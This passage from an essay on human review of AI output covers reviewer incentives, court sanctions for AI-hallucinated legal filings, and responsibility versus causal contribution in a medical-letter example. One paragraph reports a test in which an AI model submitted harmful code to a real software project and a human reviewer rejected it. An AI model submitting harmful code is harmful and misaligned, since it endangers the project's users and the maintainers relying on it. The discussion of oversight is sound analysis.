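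Naming the reviewer may also deter carelessness. In Lijo's example, a reviewer who bore only a tenth of the cost of an escaped error had no reason to check. Making the reviewer liable for the full cost would remove that problem. The penalty has to be larger if few errors come to light. If only one in ten is discovered, the reviewer would have to lose ten times the cost of each discovered error to have the same incentive.

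Deterrence works only on people who could have done better. It can make a lawyer look up a citation, but it can't give a doctor more time or help someone follow a proof that is beyond them. Evidence from the courts doesn't clearly show whether penalties reduce errors. In its *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), Vaquill, a company that sells legal AI, counted the US decisions involving lawyers in Charlotin's database: 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 10 October. Pfefferkorn notes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the problem persisted despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses. But lawyers were also using AI more, so there might have been more cases without the penalties.

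Human reviewers do stop serious errors. In a 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, an AI model submitted harmful code to a real software project, and a human reviewer rejected it. The cardiologists who worked with AMIE caught most of the fabrications they were known to have seen. Such cases are good reasons to keep people involved, but an organisation can't infer from them how many errors its own reviewers will catch.

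### Who answers for an error and what caused it

Suppose the doctor with three minutes per letter approves the one that lists 5 milligrams of the blood thinner instead of 2.5, and the patient bleeds. A newer model would have copied the dose correctly, the doctor would have opened the chart if given ten minutes, and a program that compares doses would have flagged the difference. Any one of these changes would have prevented the harm.

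*Legal responsibility* is about who has to answer for the harm. A court or a medical board might hold the doctor responsible for signing the letter, the hospital for how it organised the work, or both. *Causal contribution* is about what would have changed the outcome. Lawyers use a similar idea in the "but-for" test, which an act passes if the harm would not have happened without it. In this example, the model, the lack of time, the missing program and the doctor's decision not to open the chart all pass the test.

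These contributions don't add up to 100%. Suppose 20 errors escape in 1,000 letters. The newer model would have prevented 8 of them, more time would have prevented 12, and the program would have prevented 10. The total is 30 because some errors are counted more than once. The hospital therefore can't divide the 20 errors between the model and the doctors, although a court can still divide the damages. Kambhampati gives the person the credit and blame for a result's accuracy, but that is a judgment about who should answer for the result, not a measure of how much the person contributed.

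To reduce errors, the hospital should compare what each change costs with how many errors it prevents. Changing the program may be the best option even if the doctor is fully liable. Disciplining the doctor might make that doctor more careful, but the next doctor will still have the same model and only three minutes to check its output.
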